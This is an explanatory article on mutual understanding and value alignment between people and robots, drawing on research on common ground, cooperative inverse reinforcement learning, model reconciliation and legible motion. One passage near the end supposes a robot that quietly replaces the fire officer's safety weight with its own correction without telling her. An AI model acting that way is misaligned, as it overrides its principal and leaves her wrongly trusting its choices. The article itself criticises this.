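# Mutual understanding between humans and autonomous systems as a basis for trust and communication

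## What it means for a person and a machine to understand each other

A person and an autonomous system understand each other when each has a roughly correct picture of what the other is trying to do and why. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions towards a goal. Most of the research concerns robots, a word researchers use for both physical and simulated machines. Mutual understanding matters because robots now do work in which goals compete, and a person who cannot tell which goal a robot puts first has no good way to correct it or decide when to rely on it. Many researchers expect mutual understanding to bring trust, smoother teamwork and quicker recovery from mistakes. Most of the concepts they use predate robots and come from psychology and the study of conversation.

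Suppose a fire officer outside a damaged warehouse is directing a robot that is looking for people inside. The robot has to get from the loading bay to the offices. It can take a short corridor with a sagging ceiling or a safer but slower route through the yard. On a scale from 0 to 10, the corridor scores 6 for expected damage and 2 for time lost, while the yard scores 1 for damage and 8 for time.

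### Values, mental models and theory of mind

Which route is better depends on a value function, which in this research means the weights that fix how much each goal of a task matters. The weights usually add up to 1, so that caring more about one goal means caring less about another. Suppose the officer gives safety 0.7 and speed 0.3. The corridor then costs her 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 and the yard 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1, and she wants the yard. A robot with the two weights reversed gets 3.2 for the corridor and 5.9 for the yard, and heads for the corridor. Both have the same facts and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. The choice flips at a safety weight of about 0.55. (Elsewhere in machine learning "value function" means something different, the total reward a system can expect from a given situation onwards.)

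Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, used a value function of this kind in a game where a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map. The function weights four goals (saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources), and the weights sum to 1. The task in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the warehouse. A person searches a series of sites for threats, and at each one a robot recommends whether to deploy a second, armoured robot for protection. Deploying it takes 10 units of time, and meeting a threat without it takes away 10 units of health. A person who gives health a weight of 0.7 should therefore want the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeds about 43%.

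A mental model is one party's working picture of the task or of the other party, which it uses to predict what will happen next. The officer's model includes the floor plan, the state of the robot's battery and some idea of the robot's goal. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that everyone in a complex system of people and machines forms a model of the other participants as well as of the process they control. They warn that people often infer a colleague's thinking from their own, which usually fails with machines. An officer who would never walk under a sagging ceiling may assume that the robot won't either.

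Theory of mind is narrower than a mental model: it is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to another and to predict behaviour from them. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were writing about chimpanzees. They thought "theory" the right word because nobody can observe a mental state directly, and because attributing such states yields predictions. The officer's 0.7 is a good example of something nobody can observe. The robot has only her choices to go on, and must work back from them. Yuan and colleagues gave their robots a simple version of this ability by programming in an assumption that a cooperative person tends to accept proposals that fit her values and to reject ones that don't. (Whether such a calculation amounts to having a theory of mind is a separate dispute.)

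### Common ground

Two people can have good models of each other and still misunderstand each other, because neither knows what the other has understood. They also need common ground, which is what both know, and know that they both know, about what they are doing together. In the classic account, *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process of adding to common ground "grounding" and use a recorded conversation to show that it takes more than speaking. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their analysis, Alan did not manage to ask his question just by uttering it.

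A contribution therefore has two parts, a presentation by one party and an acceptance by the other. If the officer types that the corridor is too dangerous, that is a presentation. The robot can accept it with an acknowledgement or with a relevant next move, such as proposing a route through the yard. The amount of evidence needed depends on the task. Clark and Brennan have people aim at understanding "sufficient for current purposes", a lower and more useful standard than complete understanding. For the two routes above, the robot needs to establish only that the officer's safety weight is over 0.55. Whether it is 0.7 or 0.8 matters only if the robot comes to a pair of routes that those two weights would rank differently.

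How people check that they understand each other also depends on the medium. Face to face, nodding or pointing takes almost no effort. Over a keyboard link, even an "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt the other typist. Clark and Brennan predict that people will ground, or establish mutual understanding, with whichever techniques take the pair the least combined effort in the medium they have. An officer typing to a robot behind a wall will therefore probably check understanding less often than she would with a colleague beside her.

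Klein and colleagues applied the idea to machines. In their account, joint activity requires participants to agree (often tacitly) to work together, to be able to predict and redirect one another, and to maintain common ground. They did not think the machines of 2004, or any then in prospect, could enter fully into such an agreement. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, raise a similar doubt about language models, programs that produce text after training on human writing. They suggest that mutual knowledge and belief may not be a sensible aim with these models, which can pick up a partner's words for things through mere repetition, with no shared plan behind them. They therefore have people and a model solve a puzzle together, and take successful coordination of actions as the evidence of grounding. That seems the right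 standard for the warehouse too, where the robot's turn towards the yard is better evidence that it has understood than a message reading "understood".

### Agreement is something else

A robot can understand an officer's goals without sharing them, though the two are easy to confuse. Four numbers distinguish them: the weight the officer puts on safety, the robot's estimate of that weight, the weight the robot itself acts on, and the officer's estimate of the weight the robot acts on.

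| Situation | Officer's safety weight | Robot's estimate of it | Weight the robot acts on | Officer's estimate of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They understand each other and agree | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| They understand each other and disagree | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| They agree but misunderstand each other | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Only the robot understands, and they disagree | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

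Disagreement need not be disastrous when the two fully understand each other, because the officer knows that the robot will favour the corridor and she can overrule it. The last row is the dangerous one, because she assumes that the robot shares her caution and so doesn't watch it.

Psychologists who study couples have long measured understanding, agreement and perceived agreement separately. Purnine and Carey did this in *Dyadic coorientation* by asking 76 cohabiting couples about their own and their partners' sexual preferences. A glossary by the psychologist Kenny likewise distinguishes a person's belief that someone shares her opinion ("assumed agreement") from her belief that someone sees her as she sees herself ("assumed understanding").

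Robot experiments differ in whether they allow understanding without agreement, or agreement without understanding. In the scouting game of Yuan and colleagues, the robots have no values of their own and act on their latest estimate of the commander's, so a correct estimate produces agreement at once. Bhat and colleagues give the person and the robot separate weights, and their robot can estimate the person's while acting on its own. One of their simulations also comes close to the third row of the table. The robot and the simulated person were both extremely averse to risk, yet trust generally stayed very low. The robot chose by expected losses, while the simulated person judged each recommendation by the outcome at that site, so caution looked like wasted time wherever no threat appeared. Matching weights did not help someone who could not see the robot's reasoning, though this person was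 simulated and the researchers had designed it to judge by outcomes.

### Prediction without reasons

Someone who presses the button for the fourth floor can predict almost perfectly what the lift will do without attributing reasons to it. This kind of prediction may be enough in many other situations. The paper *Chimpanzee minds* sets out a "behavioural abstraction hypothesis", on which a chimpanzee classes pursed lips and bristling hair as a threat display, expects a charge, and gets out of the way, without needing to attribute anger or intention to the other animal.

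The officer could do the same. After a morning's work she has noticed that the robot steers round standing water, so she can predict what it will do at the next puddle. Her rule doesn't cover what happens when the water lies between the robot and a voice calling for help, because she has never seen the robot face that choice. She could work out the answer if she knew the robot's weights. Klein and colleagues describe an aviation case in which the difference matters. Ice builds up on an aircraft's wings, and the automation compensates for the uneven lift without showing that it is doing so. The crew sees nothing wrong until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct. A pilot who predicted level flight would have been right until then, but poorly prepared to take over.

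Improving one side's understanding can weaken the other's, a problem that bears on much of the later research. Klein and colleagues warn that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that operators may then be reluctant to adapt to it. If the robot revises its estimate of the officer's priorities after every message, it may come to understand her better but become harder for her to anticipate.

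### How many layers a task needs

Philosophers and economists often define common knowledge as an endless chain in which each party knows something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* advises readers to treat "common knowledge" and "mutual belief" in quotations as synonyms of "common ground". The endless chain is a poor description of anything in a person's head. In the chapter of *Using Language* on common ground, Clark (1996) counts the statements it requires. Two people need 2, 4, 8 and 16 statements at the first four levels, and three people need 3, 9, 27 and 81.

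Clark prefers the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which a single shared basis replaces the chain. When two people look at a shell on a beach, each is aware of the scene, and the scene shows each of them that the other is aware of it too and that there is a shell. The higher levels of the chain follow from this without anyone having to think them through. But people can be wrong about whether they have such a basis. For example, the officer might send a warning about the corridor that never arrives, while the robot detects the sagging ceiling with its own sensors. Both then have the right information about the ceiling, but if she concludes that her warning got through, she is mistaken and may rely on the next one getting through.

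People can share a display without knowing what the others have noticed on it. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on the large shared display. The brigade commander still telephoned a staff member, because the technology gave him no way to see whether the man had noticed the event.

How far along the chain the officer and the robot have to go depends on what they need to do together. If she has handed over the choice of route entirely, the robot needs only a fair estimate of her weights. If she can overrule it, she also needs to know what that estimate is. When the robot turns into the corridor, it may have misread her priorities or found the yard on fire, and she should stop it only in the first case. If the robot also has to explain itself well, it needs some idea of what she currently thinks its estimate is; otherwise it will repeat what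 she already knows and leave her mistakes uncorrected. Further steps seldom help. They might if two parties had to move at the same moment, such as a medic entering a stairwell as the robot braces the door, but even then a confirmation that both can see will normally be enough.

Experiments have to account for these differences. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a methodological paper on language research, argues that many studies credit common ground with effects that a simpler theory would explain. It proposes keeping the information constant and varying only whether it is common. In the warehouse, two groups of officers would get robots with the same correct estimate of their priorities, but only one group would see the estimate. If both groups do equally well, the benefit came from the robot being well informed, and making the understanding mutual added nothing.

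### Mutual understanding as a route to justified trust

Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, put mutual understanding at the centre of a general framework. They worry that people's trust in a robot, roughly their willingness to rely on it when something could go wrong, often doesn't match what the robot can do. Some people trust robots too little, and others trust them blindly, partly because people readily attribute thoughts and emotions to robots.

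Mazzola and colleagues' framework divides mutual understanding into human awareness and transparency. Human awareness is the robot's ability to interpret people, using models of human cognition and social behaviour to follow a gaze or recognise an intention. Transparency covers everything that makes the robot understandable to people, including movements that reveal its goal, reasons for its decisions and, at the most detailed level, the inner workings of its software. Mutual understanding is supposed to turn blind trust into "justified trust". The means that Mazzola and colleagues consider important include speech, bodily cues, combinations of several channels, and explanations fitted to the particular user.

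Neither pillar is meant to work without the other. If a robot publishes its whole route calculation while the officer is busy with a casualty, its transparency is useless because it can't detect that she isn't reading. A robot that follows her gaze and answers in a sympathetic voice, but doesn't show how it weighs speed against safety, encourages trust it may not deserve. The authors expect a robot with both abilities to behave in line with people's needs, but agreement is not a pillar, so such a robot could still weigh speed against safety in a way the officer rejects.

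This position paper reports no experiment, and part of its thesis is true by definition. Mazzola and colleagues define justified trust as confidence in machines whose capabilities meet people's expectations and which communicate enough for people to understand their behaviour. A robot whose behaviour people could not understand would therefore not earn justified trust, however reliable it was. Experiments could still test whether people who share a mutual understanding with a robot rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

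## What human-robot researchers mean by value alignment

Human-robot researchers use "value alignment" to mean the problem of getting a robot to act on a person's goals as well as understand them, but they disagree on what would solve it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions "diverse and often shallow", with some papers giving none. In work on robots, the definitions differ mainly over what must match, which may be the robot's actions and the person's wishes, two sets of weights, or what each party believes about the other. Whether a robot counts as aligned can therefore depend on which definition a researcher uses.

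### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the most influential definition. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from their choices. The paper turns this into a cooperative game between a person, H, and a robot, R. Both receive the same reward, a number that measures how well things are going for the person, but only the person knows what earns it. In symbols, the game is $\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$.

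| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | Where the robot is and which routes are open |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | The actions open to the person and to the robot | Typing a message; entering the corridor |
| $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How likely the ceiling is to fall if the robot goes under it |
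| $\Theta$ | The possible values of θ, the hidden quantity that fixes what the person wants | Every safety weight from 0 to 1 |
| $r$ | The reward both receive, given the state, both actions and θ | The weighted cost of damage and delay, with a minus sign |
| $P_0$ | The probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | How common cautious officers are |
| $\gamma$ | A discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | Finding someone now is worth more than finding them in an hour |

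Chance draws the starting state and θ, and H sees θ while R does not. At every step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and collect the reward. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions from what that player has seen so far. The best outcome is the pair of policies with the highest expected total:

$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

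The robot shares the person's reward without adopting her desires as its own. If someone's behaviour in the morning shows that she wants coffee, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want her robot to learn this and help her get it, but not to want coffee for itself.

Because success is measured by the reward earned, the robot's estimate of θ matters only insofar as it affects what the robot does. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began by thinking every θ equally likely, and assumed she was ignoring it, would then estimate θ at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to her, whereas 50 of each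 would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each. Its estimate of 0.5 is slightly wrong, but it still chooses the best option for her. She therefore has a reason to teach the robot, although the game has no rule about teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer must find incentives for an employee who has his own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because a designer who could write down the correct reward could program it in. Some later work on robots drops this strong assumption.

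The game also barely specifies how the person learns what the robot believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, but the person can follow such a policy only if she knows that belief. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) solves the game for a person who chooses actions partly to teach the robot. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that work of this kind unrealistically lets the person observe the robot's belief directly. They add the person's estimate of the robot's belief $b_R$, written $b_H(b_R)$.

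Li and colleagues point out that even a perfect estimate of the robot's belief is not enough for value alignment. The officer may know that the robot estimates her safety weight at 0.3. But if she only approves routes that are both the safest and the fastest, the robot gets no evidence that its estimate is wrong.

### Two gaps to close

Yuan and colleagues include the user's understanding of the machine in their definition of value alignment. They write $V_U$ for the user's true values, $V_{UinM}$ for the machine's estimate of them, and $V_{MinU}$ for the user's estimate of the machine's current values. Alignment means reducing two distances to zero. The first, between $V_{UinM}$ and $V_U$, is the machine's error about the user, and the second, between $V_{MinU}$ and $V_{UinM}$, is the user's error about the machine. All three sets of values are then equal.

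The officer can compare $V_{MinU}$ with $V_U$ herself when she wonders whether the robot shares her values, but neither distance measures this gap. Suppose her safety weight is 0.7, the robot's estimate is 0.5, and she guesses that the estimate is 0.7. The robot seems aligned to her, but its estimate and her guess are both off by 0.2. If she revises her guess to 0.5, the robot will seem less aligned to her, but the pair has made progress because she now understands the robot correctly.

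To measure the distances, Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two parties rank the goals and ignores the size of the weights. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A robot that gave safety 0.52 and speed 0.48 would rank them as the officer does and score 1, but it would still head for the corridor, because its preference between the two routes changes only when the weight on safety reaches about 0.55. Ranking four goals, as in the scouting game, gives more information than ranking two, but it still doesn't show how much of one goal to give up for another.

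The word "true" has a clear meaning in that game because the researchers assigned each player one of seven sets of weights as the mission, so they could check the robots' estimates against a known answer. They would have no such answer for a real fire officer, who may not have settled weights at all until she has to think about them to make a choice.

### Two sets of weights and no right answer

For Bhat and colleagues, value alignment is "the degree of dynamic goal alignment within a task". Their person and robot each score what happens at a search site by a formula of the same shape:

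$$R^o = -w_h^o\, h - w_c^o\, c$$

Here $h$ is the health lost, $c$ is the time lost, and $o$ stands for either the human or the robot. Each party's two weights add up to 1, so the closer the human's health weight is to the robot's, the more aligned they are. No threshold separates aligned from misaligned, and neither party's weights are the correct ones.

Giving the robot and the person separate weights lets researchers compare a robot that adopts a person's values with one that only knows them. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three robots. The first assumed that the person's weights were the same as its own. The second learned her weights and used them to predict whether she would accept its advice, but still based that advice on its own weights. The third learned her weights and adopted them. The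 second robot could not exist in the cooperative game, where a robot has no reward apart from the person's. A workplace might use one, though, if an employer wanted to set the robot's priorities and still have it predict how the staff would react.

The distance between a person's and a robot's weights does not determine how similarly they behave. In the simulated threat search, a deployment and an unprotected threat each carry a loss of 10 units, so the expected losses at a single site never justify deploying the armoured robot when the health weight is below 0.5. A person at 0.45 and a robot at 0.1 would therefore make the same choice at every site. A person at 0.7 and a robot at 0.6 have closer weights but would disagree wherever the chance of a threat lay between 43% and 67%.

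Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found a similar split in data from people. She proposed four measures of how well a person's reward function matches a machine's, tested them in an experiment, and found two factors underlying the scores. "Feature alignment" is similarity in the goals the two parties consider and the weights they give them, and "policy alignment" is similarity in what they would do. A study that reports only one may miss a mismatch in the other.

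### When people adapt to machines as well

In what Sanneman calls transparent value alignment, the robot infers a person's goals and explains to her what it has inferred so far. An earlier paper, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021), gives the reason for these explanations. Good teaching depends on tracking what the learner currently believes, which people may find difficult or impossible, so the robot should show them where its knowledge of their goals is incomplete. The person's understanding of the robot is thus mainly a means of teaching it faster, whereas Yuan and colleagues make it half of the aim.

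Sanneman and Shah also propose ways to check that understanding. A researcher can ask the person to describe how the robot decides, to identify the goals it considers and weight them, to choose the path it would rate highest, or to demonstrate such a path. The last two tasks matter because someone may know every weight and still be unable to work out what the robot will do.

"Bidirectional human-AI alignment" is much broader. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and defined it as two connected processes. "Aligning AI to Humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise machines. "Aligning Humans to AI" covers the changes in thought and behaviour that help people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. It does not mean that people should take on a machine's values. "Humans" here includes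 people who never use a system but are affected by it. A drawback of this breadth is that the definition sets no point at which alignment has succeeded.

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) measured the effect of mutual adaptation. They trained two partners to get one of them across a grid of obstacles, and penalised either partner if its behaviour drifted more than a set amount from where it began. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of runs, against 70.3% when only the machine adapted. But the "human" partner was a second neural network, programmed to revise its signals occasionally. The comparison version also lacked several other components, including one that gave guidance, so the gain may not come from two-way adaptation alone.

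Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, question whether there is a fixed set of preferences to align with, like the unchanging θ in the cooperative game. They propose judging the whole interaction instead, with a reward at each step that depends on everything both parties have done so far, because satisfying people from moment to moment can harm them later. The officer might like a robot that never interrupts her, but after an hour she might have stopped checking its routes. The proposal is sensible but incomplete. If the person's preferences no longer determine what counts as a good outcome, someone else has to decide, and the formula doesn't specify who.

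### The definitions on four cases

Suppose again that the officer's safety weight is 0.7 and that the robot acts on its estimate of that weight. The estimate is either accurate or far off, and the officer is either right or wrong about whether it is accurate.

| | Cooperative game | Two gaps | Match of weights | Transparent value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights match and she knows it | Success | Both closed | Aligned | Success |
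| The weights match but she thinks they differ | Success, unless her needless corrections cost something | She misreads the robot | Aligned | The robot has learned but has not made this clear |
| The weights differ and she knows it | Reward lost until she has taught the robot | The robot misreads her | Misaligned | The robot has more to learn, and she can see what to teach |
| The weights differ but she thinks they match | Reward lost, and she sees no need to teach | Each misreads the other | Misaligned | Failure in both directions |

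If value alignment is defined as a match of weights, what the person knows doesn't affect whether she and the robot count as aligned. An experiment that varies only how well the weights match therefore tests agreement. If people trust the better-matched robot more, mutual understanding may have played no part.

In the cooperative game, her ignorance matters only if it lowers the reward. The reward falls if she wrongly thinks that the robot is reckless and loses time by recalling it from a safe route. But if she only worries, and the robot still finds everyone, the result is as good as if she had known that it wasn't reckless. That standard seems too lenient for a rescue team, which has to decide whether to send the same robot into the next building.

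She could test the robot to find out which row she is in. Suppose she gives it one pair of routes where the preference changes at a safety weight of 0.65, and another where it changes at 0.75. If the robot takes the cautious route in the first pair and the fast one in the second, its weight must be between 0.65 and 0.75. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) treats such tests as a problem in their own right and defines exact alignment by behaviour. Every policy that is best by the robot's reward $R'$ must also be best by the person's reward $R$, or $OPT(R') \subseteq OPT(R)$. By this definition, weights of 0.6 and 0.7 are exactly aligned for the corridor and the yard, but they may not be in a building with different routes.

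### Are task weights values at all?

Most people would call honesty or not abandoning the injured a value, but a preference for saving 15 seconds over saving 5 points of health in a computer game is more modest. Shen and colleagues list six things a machine might align with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, what she would want if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values, by which they mean what people morally ought to do. On this list, the weights in the scouting game are closest to instructions, because the players received them as a mission, while the weights in the threat search are revealed preferences. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that preferences reliably reflect values, and Shen and colleagues note that people prefer some things that harm them.

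A weighted sum also assumes that a loss on any goal can be offset by a large enough gain on another. With weights of 0.7 on damage and 0.3 on time, the officer should accept 3 more points of damage whenever doing so saves more than 7 points of time. She may be happy to accept a scratched robot for a quicker search on those terms, but a weight cannot express a commitment never to bring a ceiling down on someone, however much time it would save. An engineer could represent that commitment as a rule that no time saving can override, but then the weights no longer describe everything she values.

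The list of goals can be wrong before anyone assigns weights to them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* argues that what a person values depends on the concepts she uses to understand a situation, and that a machine that neglects those concepts may get her values systematically wrong. Suppose the officer takes "damage" to mean injury to people and the robot takes it to mean dents in its own casing. Both can give it a weight of 0.7, and a comparison of their weights would show a perfect match even though they value very different things.

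The narrow meaning has an advantage because researchers can assign, estimate and check weights. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a robot has correctly understood loyalty. "Priorities" would still be a better word for what these experiments study, and their results should not count as evidence about moral values without further argument. Bhat and colleagues, for instance, suggest that value alignment matters partly because it makes machines morally acceptable in complex social situations, but a task in which people trade health points against seconds cannot show that it has this effect.

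### Whose values, and what if they are mistaken?

The cooperative game has only one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention several people with competing goals as an interesting extension, and compare it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that work even when people pursue their own ends. The comparison fits the warehouse example because people there could gain by misreporting what they value. The officer gives safety 0.7, while a worker trapped in the offices wants speed above all and gives safety 0.2. Their average is 0.45, so the robot takes the corridor. If the building's owner also counts, and gives safety 0.8 because he fears a collapse, the average rises to about 0.57 and the robot goes through the yard. The worker could bring it back to the corridor by claiming not to care about safety at all, which would lower the average to 0.5.

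So even a robot that estimates everyone's weights perfectly can't choose an action until someone decides whose weights count and how to combine them. Shen and colleagues favour combining individual views fairly, using methods from the theory of voting and collective choice. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. Mutual understanding also becomes harder, because the officer must know that the robot is acting on a compromise, or she will think it chose the corridor because it misread her priorities.

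The person may also be wrong. Bhat, Shi and colleagues describe simulations by Milli and colleagues that compared a robot that obeyed orders literally with one that acted on its estimate of the preferences behind them. Literal obedience was a mistake when the person was not perfectly rational. But only the orders could be wrong, and they were still judged by the person's underlying preferences. In the cooperative game, those preferences cannot be mistaken because θ is correct by definition.

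Real people can be mistaken in ways that call for different responses. If the officer insists on the yard only because she believes the ceiling is about to fall, and the robot's sensors show that it is sound, she has a fact wrong and the robot should tell her. If she knows all the facts but cares too little about the workers inside, more information will not help. A robot might then act on what she would want if she were better informed and more rational, but Shen and colleagues note that it would have to correct the preferences it observes, and that it cannot learn how to correct them from observation alone.

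The robot should not choose that correction alone. If it replaces the officer's 0.7 with 0.5 without telling her, she is in the last row of the table, relying on a match that does not exist. A robot can learn an officer's weights without acting on them, as one of the three robots in the threat search did. In a rescue, though, the people responsible for the operation should set that limit beforehand, and the officer should know about it before she sends the robot in.

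## How two-way communication differs from explanation by the machine alone

In one-way explanation, a robot explains its decisions but does not change them in response to what a person replies. Yuan and colleagues call this "static machine–dynamic human communication", because the person's understanding of the robot develops while the robot's way of deciding stays the same. In two-way communication, which they call "dynamic machine–dynamic human", the robot also changes its decisions during the task as it learns what the person values.

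One-way explanation can still look like a conversation. In most explainable systems, according to Yuan and colleagues, a person's input affects how the system explains its decisions but rarely affects the decisions. The fire officer might ask why the robot is heading for the corridor, complain that the answer is too technical and get a simpler one, but the robot would still enter the corridor. Learning can be one-way too. If a robot worked out her priorities from recordings of earlier rescues, it would have learned from her, but she would not know what it had concluded.

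### Correcting the person's picture

Early programs that explained their plans mostly did so in terms of their own model of the task, which suited engineers who knew the program well. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a "soliloquy" and proposes that the robot start from the person's model instead. In this process, called model reconciliation, the robot looks for the smallest correction to the person's model that would make the robot's plan look like the best one available.

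One example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Its plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck, drive and put it down. The person doesn't know about tucking and expects the same plan without that step. She is missing three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, it also requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. The robot only needs to tell her that driving requires a tucked arm for her to see that no shorter plan would work.

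In their notation, $\mathcal{M}^R$ is the robot's model and $\mathcal{M}^H$ is the person's. A model contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $\mathcal{M}$, and $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is already the cheapest in $\mathcal{M}^R$. A complete explanation turns $\mathcal{M}^H$ into a new model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ in which it is also the cheapest:

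$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

To find the shortest such explanation, the program starts from the person's model, makes one change at a time and checks after each whether the plan has become optimal. Every change must bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so the robot can't explain itself with claims that contradict its own model. The search takes much longer when the models differ more. In one set of test problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences and up to almost two hours with ten.

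The shortest explanation can also stop working. If the person later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, she will think the robot should tuck its arm and then crouch as a separate step, so the plan will look wrong again. The robot can prevent this by telling her at the start that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Learning about the remaining difference will then not make the plan look worse than the alternatives.

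A year later, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a mock search-and-rescue task, reported in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The 27 players in the main study saw a robot's route on a map that might be out of date, and had to judge whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. They could give up a few points for an explanation, which corrected their map. Players who asked for one mostly judged correctly. But about a third of the time, players also asked for an explanation when the route was already the best one on their own map, probably because checking it themselves was hard.

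The experiment also measured how avoiding explanations affects the cost of a robot's plans. A robot can do without explanations by following the plan that the person expects, if that plan is feasible. On average, the robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the person's map, while plans that needed no corrections had a cost of 16.

Later work has kept the basic definition of an explanation but loosened parts of the method. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there may be several equally short explanations and that people don't value them equally. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person's questions add constraints to the planning problem, so "why not the yard?" becomes a requirement that the route go through the yard. This gives the person more influence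 over the discussion than model reconciliation does. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update that makes the robot's optimal plan optimal in the person's model too.

That definition doesn't require the person to accept the robot's goal. Suppose the robot gives safety a weight of 0.3, but the officer believes the weight is 0.7. She expects the robot to take the yard, so its choice of the corridor makes no sense to her. Once it tells her the actual weight, she can see that the corridor is the best plan for its goal. The explanation is then complete, and the robot goes under the sagging ceiling. Chakraborti and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that the person might instead negotiate a change to the robot's model, but their method doesn't include the negotiation.

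### Moving so that people can guess the goal

A robot can also show its goal by how it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, 2013) distinguish two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. If a robot hand reaches straight for the right-hand one of two neighbouring bottles, its motion is predictable, but an observer can't tell at first which bottle it is reaching for. Swinging out to the right is less predictable but more legible, because the observer can identify the target sooner.

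Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer's guess as follows:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\, P(G)$$

The robot has followed the path $\xi$ from its starting point $S$ to its current position $Q$. $C$ is the cost of that path, $V_G$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching goal $G$ from a given point, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. A goal therefore becomes more probable if the path so far has been an efficient start toward it.

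Suppose the warehouse robot faces two doors, both 4 metres ahead, one 3 metres to the left and the other 3 metres to the right, so each is 5 metres away. Its goal is the right-hand door, and the officer expects it to take the shortest path. If it drives 1 metre straight towards that door, it is 4 metres from it and about 4.8 from the other, and the formula gives the right-hand door a probability of 69%. If it instead drives 1 metre directly to the right, the distances are about 4.5 and 5.7 metres and the probability is 77%. This makes the robot's goal clearer but the whole trip about half a metre longer. Dragan and Srinivasa's program searches for the path that keeps the probability of the true goal as high as possible, with extra weight on the early part of the movement.

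Researchers recruited 432 people online to judge videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earned a higher score for a faster correct answer. Their average score was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. The other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. For HERB, the supposedly predictable reach matched no better than the legible one. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was too big and would knock over the other object. So even a robot designed only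 to show its goal needs some information about the person watching.

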